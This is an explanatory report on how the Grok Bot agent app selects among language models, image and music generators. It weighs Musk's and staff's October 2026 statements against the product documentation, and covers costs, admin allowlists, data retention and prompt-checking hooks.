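# How Grok Bot Chooses Among AI Models and Media Generators

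## What Grok Bot is and what a model router does

Grok Bot is an app of always-on AI agents that SpaceXSI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, launched on 11 August 2026. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, an AI that reads and writes text, to carry out a job in steps. It opens websites, runs commands and edits files until the job is done or a person has to approve something. On 7 October Musk wrote that the company would use "the best back end model for any given task", including rivals' models, as Constantin reported in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (2026).

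A model router is software that selects the model or outside service that will handle each request. Grok Bot users can't choose the model themselves because the app has no model picker (a menu of models), according to *Grok Bot security*, xAI's manual for companies deciding whether to allow the product.

### An agent with its own computer

*Grok Bot*, xAI's launch-day manual, uses "Bot" to mean a single persistent agent with a name. One user can have many Bots, each with its own job. SpaceXAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), gives examples from the company's own offices: a sales Bot that updates the customer database from call transcripts and drafts follow-up messages, and an operations Bot that processes invoices arriving in Gmail. The announcement is promotional, and its praise comes from people identified by first name and department, so it is better evidence of how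 the product is designed than of how well it works.

The Bots work on a computer in the cloud, with a browser, a file store and a command line. Files and sign-ins stay there between tasks, and work continues after the user closes the laptop. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* describes the programs on the user's own desktop and phone as "thin clients for chat, review, and approvals". All of a user's Bots share the same computer, though each has its own screen. One Bot can therefore easily pick up where another left off, but a login left there by one Bot is also open to all the others. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* warns users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary.

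Users can connect apps such as Gmail, Slack and Notion. The Bot can then send these services structured commands instead of clicking through their web pages. xAI's *Use the computer and apps* recommends using a connection where one is available because it is more reliable. The Bot can do no more through a connection than the user's own account allows, so if a colleague has shared a spreadsheet with the user as view-only, the Bot can view it but not edit it.

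Much of Grok Bot's work starts without a new request. A user can turn a task into a routine, which runs on a schedule (for example, an inbox digest every weekday at eight) or after an event such as a Slack message. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* advises against triggers as broad as "every new message", partly because they use up the user's allowance.

A feature called Auto Review checks what a Bot is about to do. Most actions proceed immediately. When one needs permission, a card appears in the chat with the proposed action and its inputs, and the user can allow it once, allow similar actions from then on, or deny it. Cards from chat requests wait indefinitely, but a card from a routine expires after 30 minutes, and the Bot doesn't take the action. Email that a routine sends from the Bot's own address stays a draft until the user presses Send.

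### Who owns what

Nearly all the company names changed during 2026. Musk launched xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it had acquired xAI, according to SpaceXSI's list of announcements, and the business became SpaceXAI. On 4 October Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Developers still use the models through the "xAI API" (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), and the Grok Bot manuals are still on xAI's website.

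Cursor, the company behind a popular AI coding editor, supplies the accounts and servers for Grok Bot. It began working with SpaceXAI on training models in April 2026, and about two months later SpaceX agreed to buy it for $60 billion. Verdict, citing a regulatory filing, reported that the deal took effect on 14 August. Grok Bot had come out three days earlier. Both companies announced it, SpaceXAI on its website and Cursor in a forum post titled *Introducing Grok Bot*.

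The merger is therefore complete, and the Cursor brand has since disappeared. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* noted in August that Cursor was keeping its name, but on 30 November the coding product became Grok Build, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX already had a coding tool of that name, which runs in a terminal, and the brand now covers both. Grok Bot, despite the near-identical name, is a separate product for errands and office work. A week before the change, its manuals still referred to Cursor accounts and servers.

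### Four things that go by the name of routing

People use "routing" loosely for at least four mechanisms, which probably get mixed up because all four can occur in a single task. The product's own literature adds a fifth sense. Cursor's *Grok Bot* tells users that "you aren't the router between tools", where the router is a person copying things from one program into another.

Suppose a user asks for a two-line reply to a dinner invitation, and an hour later asks why two sets of accounts disagree by $4,000. Almost any current model can write the reply, but explaining the discrepancy may require a large, expensive one. A router that chooses by difficulty tries to send each request to the cheapest tier (a group of models with similar price and ability) that will do the job well. But it has to estimate the difficulty before there is an answer to look at, and short requests aren't always easy.

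Suppose the same user now wants a birthday song. The difficulty of the request doesn't matter, because a model that outputs only text can't produce audio, however capable it is. SpaceXSI's language model Grok 4.7 accepts text and images but outputs only text, according to SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*, so a different model has to make any picture or song. Choosing a model by output type is usually much simpler than judging difficulty. Musk's October list mixed the two kinds of choice. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's language model, is a direct substitute for Grok. Midjourney makes images and Suno makes music, so neither could replace Grok 4.7 at anything it does.

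A fallback is a second choice for when the first one fails. Grok Bot's sign-in procedure uses several. The Bot looks for a login in Vault, the app's password store, then tries a connected password manager such as 1Password, and then shows the user a secure form. If a form can't complete the step, as with a bank's card verification, the user takes over the computer. With models, the failure might be an outage, a refusal, or a supplier ending access. OpenAI had set 12 November as the date Cursor would lose access to its models. It later extended the access without naming a new end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Using a rival's model because Grok's servers are down doesn't mean that anyone has judged the rival better at the job.

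A substitution similar to a fallback can also happen when nothing has failed. On 2 November SpaceXSI retired one of its image models. It now serves requests for that model with a newer one, at a lower price, without any software evaluating the request to choose a model.

A Bot that delegates gives another agent a whole job, whereas a router assigns a single request to a model. In the launch announcement, an engineering Bot reproduces a bug, files the ticket and passes the fix to a debugging Bot. A Bot can also start a Cloud Agent, a separate Cursor agent for coding work. The agent that receives the job works through its own series of steps, and a model has to be chosen for each one. The two agents may run on the same model, and the handoff doesn't show whether they do.

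### Tokens, and why an agent uses so many

Suppliers price language models by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. They charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Input tokens cost $0.50 per million if the model has already processed them and the results are stored in the prompt cache. All three prices double for requests with more than 200,000 input tokens.

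A chat question may need only one call, meaning one request to the model and one response. With 500 tokens in and 300 out, the cost is

500 × $2/1,000,000 + 300 × $6/1,000,000 = $0.0028,

or a little over a quarter of a cent.

An agent can't do its job in one call, because the second step depends on what the first one turns up. The model reads the instructions and proposes an action, such as opening the inbox. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text. Then the model reads everything again, the result included, and proposes the next action. The rereading is what costs money. The model itself retains nothing from one call to the next, so each call has to supply the history so far. If the first call has *c* tokens of input and every step adds *g* more, then *n* calls read

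*n* × *c* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total, and the second term grows with the square of the number of calls.

Suppose a hypothetical but ordinary job takes 30 calls. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and background, adds 2,000 tokens of input at each later step, and produces 300 tokens of output per call. The last call has 68,000 tokens of input, but the model processes 1.17 million input tokens across all 30 calls. At Grok 4.7's prices, the job costs about $2.39, nearly all of it for input. If every repeated token qualifies for the cache price, the total falls to about 74 cents, still more than 250 times the cost of the chat question. If the job takes 60 calls, the total input grows about three and a half times. SpaceXSI sells developers a partial remedy called Context Compaction, which shortens a long conversation for reuse in later calls.

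Auto Review adds more model calls, because the reviewer is a separate model from the one doing the work. *Approvals, security, and privacy* describes it as checking each action, while *Grok Bot security* mentions only risky ones. If it does check every action, the 30-call job becomes close to 60 calls, even without any delegation. This makes "the model behind Grok Bot" an imprecise phrase. A router could pick one model for the whole task or pick again at every call, and a single task might use several models without the user noticing.

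### Why a company would route at all

Cost is the obvious reason to split work between models. Suppose a small model costs a tenth as much per token as a large one and can handle 70 percent of an agent's token use, such as opening pages and copying names into a table. Moving that share to the small model cuts the bill to 37 percent of the cost of using only the large model, as long as the small model doesn't make mistakes that take extra calls to repair. SpaceXSI has a further reason to care about the split, because it has to pay for calls to another company's model but can run Grok on computers that SpaceX already has. The company also markets Grok on price. In September it advertised Grok 4.7 as twice as fast and half as expensive as comparable models, which is a seller's claim but shows where the company thinks its advantage lies.

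Grok 4.7 Fast is the same model as Grok 4.7, run faster at twice the standard price per token (one and a half times for very long inputs). Someone on a voice call with a Bot, which the November edition of xAI's *Grok Bot* offers as an alternative to typing, will notice a pause of a few seconds, but nobody will notice if the routine that sorts the overnight mail takes ten minutes longer. A router that can detect whether a person is waiting can use the faster version only in those cases.

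In October, Musk gave quality as the reason. That is reasonable, since models have different strengths and the best one at prose may not be the best at spreadsheets.

A less discussed reason to use a router is spare capacity. A company's chips can process only so many requests at once, and when they are full, new requests wait or fail. SpaceXSI already lets developers pay more for a higher place in the queue. A router can also send the overflow to a supplier with room. That supplier may itself use the company's computing centres. In May SpaceXSI agreed to give Anthropic access to Colossus 1, one of its computing centres, and five months later Musk named Anthropic's Claude among the models his own company would use.

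These reasons often conflict. The best model for a job may be the most expensive, and the model with spare capacity may be neither good at the job nor cheap. A user with a model picker can make that trade-off by paying more for an important task or accepting a slower answer to a trivial one, but in Grok Bot the company makes it.

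## What Musk and SpaceX said in October 2026

Most of what SpaceX has disclosed about how Grok Bot chooses among models and media generators comes from a few posts on X. *머스크 그록 봇, 모든 봇을 경쟁사 클로드 오푸스 5.5로 구동…미드저니·Suno도 거명* (송, 2026) reported from Korea a day later that posts by Musk and one staff member were the only public evidence, and that no official product page supported them.

### Musk's two posts

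Musk's first post began "Going forward" and promised to use "the best back end model for any given task". A back-end model works behind the product, out of the user's sight. He named Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, and also mentioned "other leading APIs". In the text that Constantin quoted, his test for the best model was "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome".

Teslanorth reported that Musk posted it at 11:46 pm on 6 October and tbreak gave the date as 7 October, as 송 pointed out. Both are right, depending on the time zone. X builds the time of posting into each post's ID number, and the ID of Musk's post gives a time of 06:46 UTC on 7 October, which was 11:46 pm on 6 October in California.

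Musk gave no start date. "Going forward" could mean from that minute or from whenever the engineers finish, and "will" fits either.

He also didn't say which service would handle which tasks. This matters much more for Claude, which can do the same jobs as Grok 4.7, than for Suno, which is the only option for songs because SpaceXSI has no music model of its own. Nor did Musk make clear whether Grok 4.7 was still a candidate, an omission that 송 credits the Daily Beirut with noticing. Dropping Grok 4.7 would be odd, since SpaceXSI can run it without paying a supplier, but Musk's list starts with "including" and names only outside services, so it is unclear whether he meant to keep it.

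Within twelve hours, Musk posted a follow-up that is the basis for a common account of Grok Bot, in which it chooses a model by how hard the question is. *Elon Musk dobla las manos* (Miranda, 2026) quotes the follow-up in Spanish, merged with the first post as if they were one. Translated back into English, it says roughly that Grok Bot will use whatever gets users the best result, with simple questions going to small, fast models and questions with complex answers going to large models. Musk's original wording may differ slightly. *Grok Bot and Claude* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-written audit of the coverage, treats the follow-up as a separate post and likewise found no company named in it.

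Musk explicitly promised routing by difficulty, but he didn't identify the small models or the large ones. The natural assumption that Grok gets the easy questions and Claude the hard ones is therefore only a guess. Anthropic also sells small models, and Grok 4.7, SpaceXSI's most powerful model for office work and coding, could just as well be one of the large ones.

Musk also wrote about questions, which are only part of what Grok Bot handles. Routines start without a question, and he didn't say whether the app would change models if a long job became difficult partway through.

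The two posts are also somewhat at odds. Small models are faster and cheaper than large ones, but they rarely give better answers. If seeking the "best outcome" means sending simple questions to small models, the choice must also account for waiting time or the company's costs, but Musk didn't say which.

### What the staff added

*Grok Bot just got a lot smarter thanks to Anthropic's Claude* (Hall, 2026) reproduces a post in which Lauren, a member of the Grok Bot team who writes as @poteto, said, "Grok Bot is getting an upgrade!" Based on the post's ID number, Lauren published it eighteen minutes after Musk's first post, so the news probably didn't surprise the team.

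Lauren was more specific than Musk about the model. According to 송, Lauren wrote that every Bot runs on Opus 5.5 and can start Cloud Agents on any model Cursor has. A Chinese article, 新智元's *Grok Bot 免费开放 Opus 5.5 直连，马斯克用"算力补贴"砸开第三方模型付费墙*, reports that Lauren confirmed that the Bot itself would run directly on Opus 5.5 and that the release had begun in batches. Both accounts are translations, perhaps of the same sentence.

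If the team was switching users in batches, two people could have sent their Bots the same request on 7 October and received answers from different companies' models, even if no router was involved.

Akshaya, a product lead at SpaceXSI, added that the company had already been using Opus 5.5 internally for some time, with excellent results. In the example given, Akshaya mentioned a feature to a Bot in passing during a customer call, and within seconds the Bot had written a full requirements document. A Cloud Agent then built the feature and left the code ready to merge. This is a poor test of Opus 5.5 because it includes no comparison with Grok 4.7 on the same request, and the hardest part, the code, came from a Cloud Agent that could have been using any model on Cursor's list.

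Users had trouble reaching Grok the day before Musk's announcement, according to a City AM report that Constantin cited, and SpaceXSI gave no official cause. If staff had already been trying Opus 5.5 for "some time", the switch to Claude was not a last-minute response to the outage. Anthropic released the model around 22 September, so the trial lasted about two weeks unless SpaceXSI had early access.

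SpaceXSI had released Grok 4.7 only about a day earlier. 송, citing tbreak, says the company had trained Grok 4.7 to understand the software that runs Grok Bot. Taken literally, Lauren's statement means that SpaceXSI gave a competitor's model a job it had just trained its own model to do.

Musk's post drew 35.9 million views and more than 4,500 replies, by Teslanorth's count. Some users asked in reply what happens to their private information when a conversation goes to an outside company such as Anthropic, and some wanted a way to opt out. 송 reported that Musk didn't explain.

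### Whether "every Bot runs on Opus 5.5" leaves room for a router

Taken literally, Lauren's and Musk's statements contradict each other, because if every call a Bot makes goes to Opus 5.5, no simple question goes to a small model. There are a few ways to reconcile them.

Perhaps Opus 5.5 runs the Bot and delegates work to other models. It would read the user's message, plan the job and decide what to hand off, such as code to a Cloud Agent on another model or a picture to Midjourney. The phrase "the Bot itself" fits this well, and so does Lauren's remark about Cloud Agents, because in it the variety of models is in the delegated work. Musk's follow-up fits badly, since a large model would have to read even a simple question before it could be sent to a small one.

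Lauren and Musk may instead have been describing different moments. Their tenses suggest that Lauren was writing about what the team was releasing that day, and Musk about where the product was heading. In that case, Opus 5.5 replaced the old default first, and a router that sorts questions by difficulty would come later, if at all.

"Runs on" might also have been loose wording for "can use", the phrase Hall used in the body of the article. A router could then send easy messages to other models without breaking Musk's rule. But this reading works only if Lauren meant something weaker than either translation conveys.

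The bill depends on which reading is correct. 新智元 gives Anthropic's prices for Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a chat question with 500 tokens in and 300 out would cost 0.8 cents, nearly three times the list price on Grok 4.7. If Opus 5.5 processes every message, that difference applies to simple messages such as "thanks" and "what time is the meeting?" as well as to hard jobs.

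新智元 also tried to check the model by testing whether the Bot knew who someone called Tibo was without looking online. The Bot knew, and 新智元 concluded that the newest model was answering. Knowing the name suggests recent training data, but it can't easily distinguish Opus 5.5 from Grok 4.7, which came out at almost the same time.

The statements best fit a setup in which Opus 5.5 runs the Bot, other models are available for delegated work, and routing by difficulty is planned. This is a judgement based on their wording, much of which is translated.

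### How "will use" became "now uses"

Hall's article appeared about eight hours after Musk's post. Its headline no longer used the future tense, and a subheading read "Grok Bot now uses Claude Opus 5.5 for intelligence". Lauren's post gave Hall some basis for using the present tense about Claude, but the release was in batches, so the subheading wasn't yet true for everyone. Hall also wrote that Claude would replace SpaceXSI's and Cursor's "less capable models", though Musk hadn't mentioned replacing anything.

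Constantin's headline, "Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk", kept Musk's future tense. The page's one-line description for search engines and social networks says "will now use". IT之家's *马斯克：Grok Bot不再只认自家模型，择优选用Claude等最佳AI* (2026) uses the present tense in its headline, which says roughly that Grok Bot no longer sticks to its own models and picks the best AI. The article itself says that the app may call on stronger outside models later.

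新智元 went much further, reporting that Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno were all connected already. It assigned difficult code and long texts to Opus 5.5, design to Midjourney, and soundtracks to Suno. Musk made no such assignments. They also conflict with Lauren's statement later in the same article, because a Bot that already runs on Opus 5.5 has no need to switch to it when the work gets hard. Miranda made a similar guess about Claude but presented it as one, writing that the agent *could* rely on it for reasoning and programming.

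The change from Musk's "will" to "now uses" is hardest to justify for Midjourney and Suno, because his statement is the only support for it. Lauren and Akshaya talked about Claude and Cursor's models, and neither reported that a media service was working in the app.

SpaceXSI's own news list doesn't give a date either. As of 3 November, it had no entry for the change, and no entries at all between the launch of shared team Bots on 28 September and a new subscription on 12 October. The company did list the use of Grok subscriptions in Warp, an outside product, and the arrival of the Composer 2.5 model in Grok Build, so a new model for its main agent app would seem to merit an entry too. Still, the omission doesn't show that the change never happened, and a post with 35.9 million views had made it public.

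The product changelog seems to have the same gap. The Stochastic Parrot searched it up to version 0.68.1, the newest on 10 October, and found no mention of Claude, Opus or Anthropic. An automated search can miss things, but 송's summary of the changelog also covers only features, such as slide decks, formatted email and a larger screen for the Bot's computer. Cursor's help article describes the routing as current practice but gives no date. As of early December 2026, neither Musk nor SpaceXSI appears to have given a start date or listed which jobs go to which model.

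### The Colossus 1 lease

Some of the October coverage connected Musk's announcement to the computing deal SpaceX and Anthropic made in May. Miranda wrote that Musk would be taking advantage of that deal. DPA's *Anthropic taps Musk data centre in surprise AI tie-up* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it would use the full capacity of Colossus 1. The data centre, near Memphis, supplies 300 megawatts, and Anthropic is to pay about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or some $40 billion in all, as Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reported. Counts of the chips inside range from 220,000 or more, which 송 takes from tbreak, to Miranda's figure of about 325,000.

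Harrison Rolfes, of the financial data company PitchBook, told Axios that SpaceX's Colossus 1 had "capacity that Grok's user base never grew into" (*How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). Leasing it out earned SpaceX income from an idle, expensive building shortly before the company filed to go public in June.

Anthropic pays SpaceX for the use of computers under the lease, while SpaceXSI pays Anthropic for the model's answers when a Bot runs on Claude. The published terms of the lease cover the power, the monthly payment, and the end date. They don't show what SpaceXSI pays per token, whether it gets a discount, what Anthropic may do with the text of users' requests, or how much notice Anthropic must give before withdrawing the model. A request from Grok Bot to Opus 5.5 may run on chips in a SpaceX building or on Anthropic's other computers, but where it runs doesn't determine its price.

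Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* (2026) reported that in January xAI's engineers lost access to Claude through Cursor. Tony Wu, a co-founder of xAI, told staff by email that Anthropic seemed to be enforcing a new policy against its major competitors. Anthropic rented chips from SpaceX four months later, but that didn't in itself reverse the decision. Anthropic may have made a new agreement for Grok Bot, or Cursor's existing arrangement for offering Claude to its own customers may have covered the new app, which uses Cursor's servers. Either way, the January block affected engineers who were building a rival AI, while the October app was for customers who wanted help with tasks like sorting their email.

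SpaceX and Anthropic can now disrupt each other's business. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, according to Fortune (2026). The press release had no such clause, and it is unclear whether the contract does. Begeek reported that by July Musk was promising not to sabotage Anthropic. Anthropic has already shown that it will cut off a competitor's access to Claude. A router that depends on "other leading APIs" can offer only the models whose owners agree to supply them. OpenAI, for example, planned to end Cursor's access in November but has since postponed the cutoff.

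### The claims and their status

In the table, a claim is "stated" if the speaker made it publicly, "documented" if the company published it on its own website, "inferred" if it is a journalist's interpretation of the statements, and "unsupported" if none of the statements backs it.

| Claim | Speaker | Date (2026) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX will use the best model for each task, including Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno | Musk | 7 October | Stated, with no start date |
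| Simple questions will go to small models and complex ones to large models | Musk | 7 October | Stated, with no models named |
| Every Bot, or the Bot itself, runs on Opus 5.5 | Lauren | 7 October | Stated; reported in translation |
| The release of Opus 5.5 is happening in batches | Lauren, in 新智元 | October | Stated; reported in translation |
| Cloud Agents can use any model Cursor has | Lauren | 7 October | Stated; reported in translation |
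| Staff used Opus 5.5 internally before the release | Akshaya, in 新智元 | October | Stated; reported in translation |
| Claude replaces SpaceXSI's and Cursor's own models | Hall | 7 October | Inferred |
| Claude could take the reasoning and programming | Miranda | 7 October | Inferred |
| Midjourney and Suno already work inside Grok Bot | 新智元 | October | Unsupported |
| Anthropic has access to Colossus 1 | SpaceXSI | 6 May | Documented |
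| Musk is using the Colossus 1 deal to bring Claude to Grok Bot | Miranda | 7 October | Unsupported |

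## How the documentation says Grok Bot selects a model

xAI's *Frequently asked questions*, last updated on 12 November 2026, says under "Can I pick the model?" that users cannot. For each task, Grok Bot picks "the backend model most likely to deliver the best outcome", which is very close to what Musk promised five weeks earlier. The entry also mentions tasks going to Opus 5.5, so the evidence that Grok Bot uses Claude is no longer limited to a few posts on X. The entry names no other model and doesn't explain how Grok Bot determines which is likely to do best.

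### The path of a request

When a user messages a Bot, the desktop or phone app sends the message to Cursor's servers. A diagram in the 23 November edition of xAI's security manual shows the model being chosen on those servers, under the label "Cursor selects the model". Any rules that the user's employer has set for its staff's Bots also take effect there.

Cursor's servers send the prompt to whichever company runs the chosen model, and the model replies with a proposed action, such as reading the spreadsheet. Auto Review may check the action first. (The manual doesn't identify the maker of the reviewing model.) The servers then contact Google, using an access token that the model never receives, and pass the contents of the sheet to the model. The Bot instead opens the agency's website in the browser on its hosted computer, signed in as the user. Whatever the Bot finds there goes into the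 next prompt, and the servers call a model again.

It is unclear whether Cursor also chooses again at that point. According to the help entry, Grok Bot picks a model "for each task", but the choice "can differ from one request to the next". Elsewhere xAI uses "model request" for a single call to a model. If "request" means that here, Grok 4.7 could read the spreadsheet and Claude could write the note. But most people would call the user's message a request, in which case one model might do the whole job.

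### The written rules

Most of the documentation's rules concern things customers can't control. The mix of models can change over time, and xAI doesn't guarantee a fixed set of vendors. Each request goes either to one of SpaceXSI's own (first-party) models or to a third-party model from a company on the list of sub-processors, which are outside companies that handle customer data on a provider's behalf.

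"First-party" seems to cover Cursor's own models as well as Grok. Cursor's *Available models* lists Grok 4.7, 4.6 and 4.5 and Composer 2.5 as first-party, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as third-party. That page describes the coding product, where users do choose a model from a menu, and Grok Bot may not use every model listed there.

The sub-processor list is the only firm limit on where a prompt can go. Cursor publishes it on its trust portal and reviews every company on it once a year, according to the security policy quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Cursor's listing in Slack's app directory, which predates Grok Bot, suggests which model providers are involved: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's Gemini and Cursor itself. The sub-processor list shows customers which companies may receive prompts, but not whether a company received a particular prompt.

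xAI's help entry also rules out exceptions: "Users cannot be routed to or away from a particular model." Yet the security manuals tell customers whose contracts restrict sub-processors to contact their account team. Perhaps Cursor can make private arrangements for large customers, or perhaps the account team's answer is that they shouldn't use Grok Bot.

These rules don't include sending simple questions to small models, which Musk described in his follow-up. They also don't cover price, speed or spare capacity, though any of these could affect which model Cursor's software picks. The rules aren't binding, since under Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* the documentation is not a commitment that any model or configuration will remain available.

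### What changed between September and November

In its first, single-page manual for administrators, Cursor answered "Partially" when asked whether a company could restrict the models Grok Bot used. Grok Bot followed a team's model allowlist (the models an administrator permits) by default, but Cursor didn't guarantee that it would. This edition probably dates from the three weeks after Grok Bot's launch, because Cursor moved the security material to new pages on 3 September, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation. The new pages kept the same rule at first, but by 12 November the answer in xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* was "No".

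| Subject | Early editions | November editions |
|---|---|---|
| Team's model allowlist | Followed by default, without a guarantee | Does not govern Grok Bot |
| Usage records | Name the model that served each request, including failovers | Show "Grok Bot usage", without the model |
| Customer's own check on prompts | Not available | Available in beta to Enterprise teams |
| US-only data residency program | Does not cover Grok Bot by default | Covers Grok Bot for customers who enrol |

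Losing the model's name from the usage records may matter more than losing the allowlist, because the allowlist was never a guarantee, while the records let a company look up afterwards which model had answered. The earlier mention of failovers, another name for fallbacks, is also good evidence that Grok Bot used them. The November security manual no longer mentions them, but that doesn't show that Grok Bot has stopped using them.

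Copies stored by a search index suggest that the allowlist rule changed in the last week of October. A copy of xAI's security manual stored on 25 October has the old rules on allowlists and usage records, and a copy of Cursor's *Grok Bot security FAQ* stored on 2 November has the new allowlist rule. But a stored copy can be older than its storage date, and these two come from different websites, which may not have changed on the same day. The rule changed no earlier than 3 September, when Cursor created the separate security pages, and no later than 2 November. The new wording on usage records was in place by 12 November.

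The help entry on choosing a model seems equally recent. A copy of xAI's *Frequently asked questions* stored on 23 October, more than two weeks after Musk's announcement, doesn't have it. The Cursor FAQ stored on 2 November refers readers to the entry "Which AI models power Grok Bot?", while xAI's edition of 12 November refers them to "Can I pick the model?" in the same place in the text. One entry probably replaced the other, although they could be separate entries on the two sites.

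In September, Cursor's *Settings and notifications* said that "Cursor manages model selection". xAI's current edition says that "Grok Bot manages model selection". This looks like a change of wording only, since the November diagram still shows Cursor selecting the model. The new editions give no reason for any of these changes.

Administrators could easily miss the allowlist rule, because Cursor's general policy points the other way. Its Security Practices, dated 25 August, promise that Cursor won't send requests to models on a customer's blocklist, as ConductAtlas records. xAI's help entry excludes Grok Bot from blocklists as well as allowlists. An administrator who had read only the general policy would expect a protection that Grok Bot doesn't offer. (Cursor Router, which chooses models in the coding product, has a different rule again.)

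### Choosing the model for a Cloud Agent

Users can choose the model for one kind of work, the coding jobs that a Bot hands to a Cloud Agent. The agent runs in the user's own Cursor account. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, the agent uses the default model from the user's Cloud Agent settings if the Bot doesn't name one. The user can change that default or tell the Bot which model to use for a particular job, and the Bot will pass the instruction on.

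Suppose a user has set Composer 2.5 as the default and asks a Bot to fix a bug in the company's website. Cursor picks a model for the Bot, perhaps Opus 5.5, which writes instructions for the agent. Composer 2.5 then writes the code. If the user had added "use Grok 4.7", Grok 4.7 would have written it. In both cases the user knows which model wrote the code but not which one wrote the instructions. Vague instructions can lead even a good coding model to fix the wrong thing.

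Setting the default is probably safer than naming a model in the request. In another forum thread, *[Bug] Agent fails with hard error on approximate model names*, a user started a Cloud Agent from Linear, a project tracker. According to the reply, typing a name such as "grok-4.5" into the task doesn't set the model, because the agent uses the default in Cursor's dashboard. A Bot may handle names better than Linear does, but it still has to pass on a name that Cursor recognises.

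This is consistent with Lauren's statement in October that Bots could start Cloud Agents on any model Cursor has. Employers also have more control over these agents than over the Bot itself. xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* describes a switch, on by default, that lets Bots delegate to Cloud Agents. An administrator can turn it off for the whole team. If it stays on, the work runs under the team's existing Cloud Agent controls, which presumably include the team's model allowlist, although the manual doesn't list the controls.

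### What happens to the data

The manuals partly answer the privacy questions that users put to Musk in October.

When Privacy Mode, a Cursor account setting, is on, neither Cursor nor any model provider, including xAI, trains on the user's Grok Bot data, according to a reply in the forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*. A team's setting applies to all its members, and if Cursor's servers can't verify the setting, they exclude the data from training. An older, stricter setting, Privacy Mode (Legacy), doesn't allow Cursor to store any data. It blocks Grok Bot because a Bot needs to store files and sign-ins.

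A provider could keep a copy of a prompt without training on it, so a separate rule called Zero Data Retention covers storage. Under Cursor's agreements, its model providers don't keep prompts or outputs, except for abuse and safety checks. For those checks, a provider may run automatic classifiers on the text and store anything the classifiers flag for investigation. Grok Bot adds no control of its own to these agreements.

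The security manual's main text attaches no condition to this protection, but the caption under the diagram begins "With Privacy Mode on". Anyone who has Privacy Mode off should probably not count on zero retention.

The rule also applies only to model providers. Cursor stores the files and browser sessions on the hosted computer, and deleting a Bot doesn't remove them. When a business customer leaves, Cursor must delete or return the data within 30 days of the customer's written instruction.

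None of these settings lets a user keep prompts away from a particular company. Someone who is happy for SpaceXSI, but not Anthropic, to process their email can turn off training, but can't keep the email from going to Claude.

Enterprise customers can check prompts with inference hooks, which came out in beta in the autumn. Before a model runs, Cursor sends the digitally signed request to a security server that the customer operates or gets from a vendor, and the server allows or denies it. The request includes what the user typed and what the Bot has collected, such as web pages and results from connected apps, so the server could block any prompt containing a client's bank details. New hooks start in Shadow mode, which records denials in the audit log but doesn't block anything, so an administrator has to change the mode before a hook can stop a prompt.

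### A company whose contract allows two providers

An accounting firm on Cursor's Enterprise plan might have a contract that allows a client's records to go to only two AI companies, SpaceXSI and Anthropic. An administrator could use the allowlist in Cursor's coding product to permit only those companies' models, but the list has no effect on Grok Bot.

If the firm then used Grok Bot's network policy to block OpenAI's website, a Bot couldn't open the site on its hosted computer. But Cursor could still send the client's records to an OpenAI model, because prompts to models go out from Cursor's servers, which the firm's network policy doesn't govern.

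An inference hook is more promising. The firm's server could deny every request that contained the client's name or account numbers, whichever model was about to receive it. Denying only the requests bound for a forbidden provider would be more useful, but would work only if each request identified its destination. xAI's overview mentions prompts, web pages and app results among the things a server can check, but not the model's name, so the firm should find out whether the request includes it before relying on this. Even then, the server could only refuse a request, not send it to a permitted model.

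Small shares of traffic add up over a long job. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Cursor chose a model afresh for every call and sent 2 percent of calls to a third provider. The chance that a 30-call job included at least one such call would be

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45,

or 45 percent, if the choices were independent of one another. As each call has to supply the history so far, a single stray call near the end could contain everything the Bot had read about the client.

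The firm probably couldn't tell afterwards from its own records which model was used. The usage page shows only "Grok Bot usage". Action Recording, an optional log for Enterprise customers, is much more detailed. Cursor's manual lists commands, websites visited, messages sent, work handed to other agents and more among the things it covers, but not the model. The security manual stored on 25 October also offered an export of users' prompts and the Bot's replies, which would at least have shown what the client's data was used for, but the 23 November edition no longer lists it.

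If SpaceXSI and Anthropic were the only model providers on the sub-processor list, the firm would be within its contract until the list changed. If OpenAI or Google were also on it, the firm couldn't rule out that they had received the records. Enrolling in the US-only data residency program wouldn't solve this, because the program restricts where processing happens, and a forbidden provider can also have computers in the United States. However, the program has its own list of supported models, which might be shorter.

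The remaining option is to ask the account team, which might agree to a restriction in writing. Until it does, the firm can turn Grok Bot off or give access only to groups that never handle this client's records. A smaller firm on the self-serve Teams plan has fewer options, because Grok Bot is on by default with no switch to turn it off, and inference hooks aren't available. Unless it moves to a plan or privacy setting that excludes Grok Bot, the firm would have to tell its staff not to use the app for that client and trust them to comply.

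## Image and music requests to Midjourney and Suno

Suno is the only music service Musk named in October, so a router has little choice about where to send a song request. It has more options for a picture request because both Midjourney and SpaceXSI have models that make pictures.

### How a language model uses a generator

In the usual design, a language model controls the task throughout. It writes the prompt for the image or music generator, which is one of its tools, meaning functions that ordinary software runs at the model's request.

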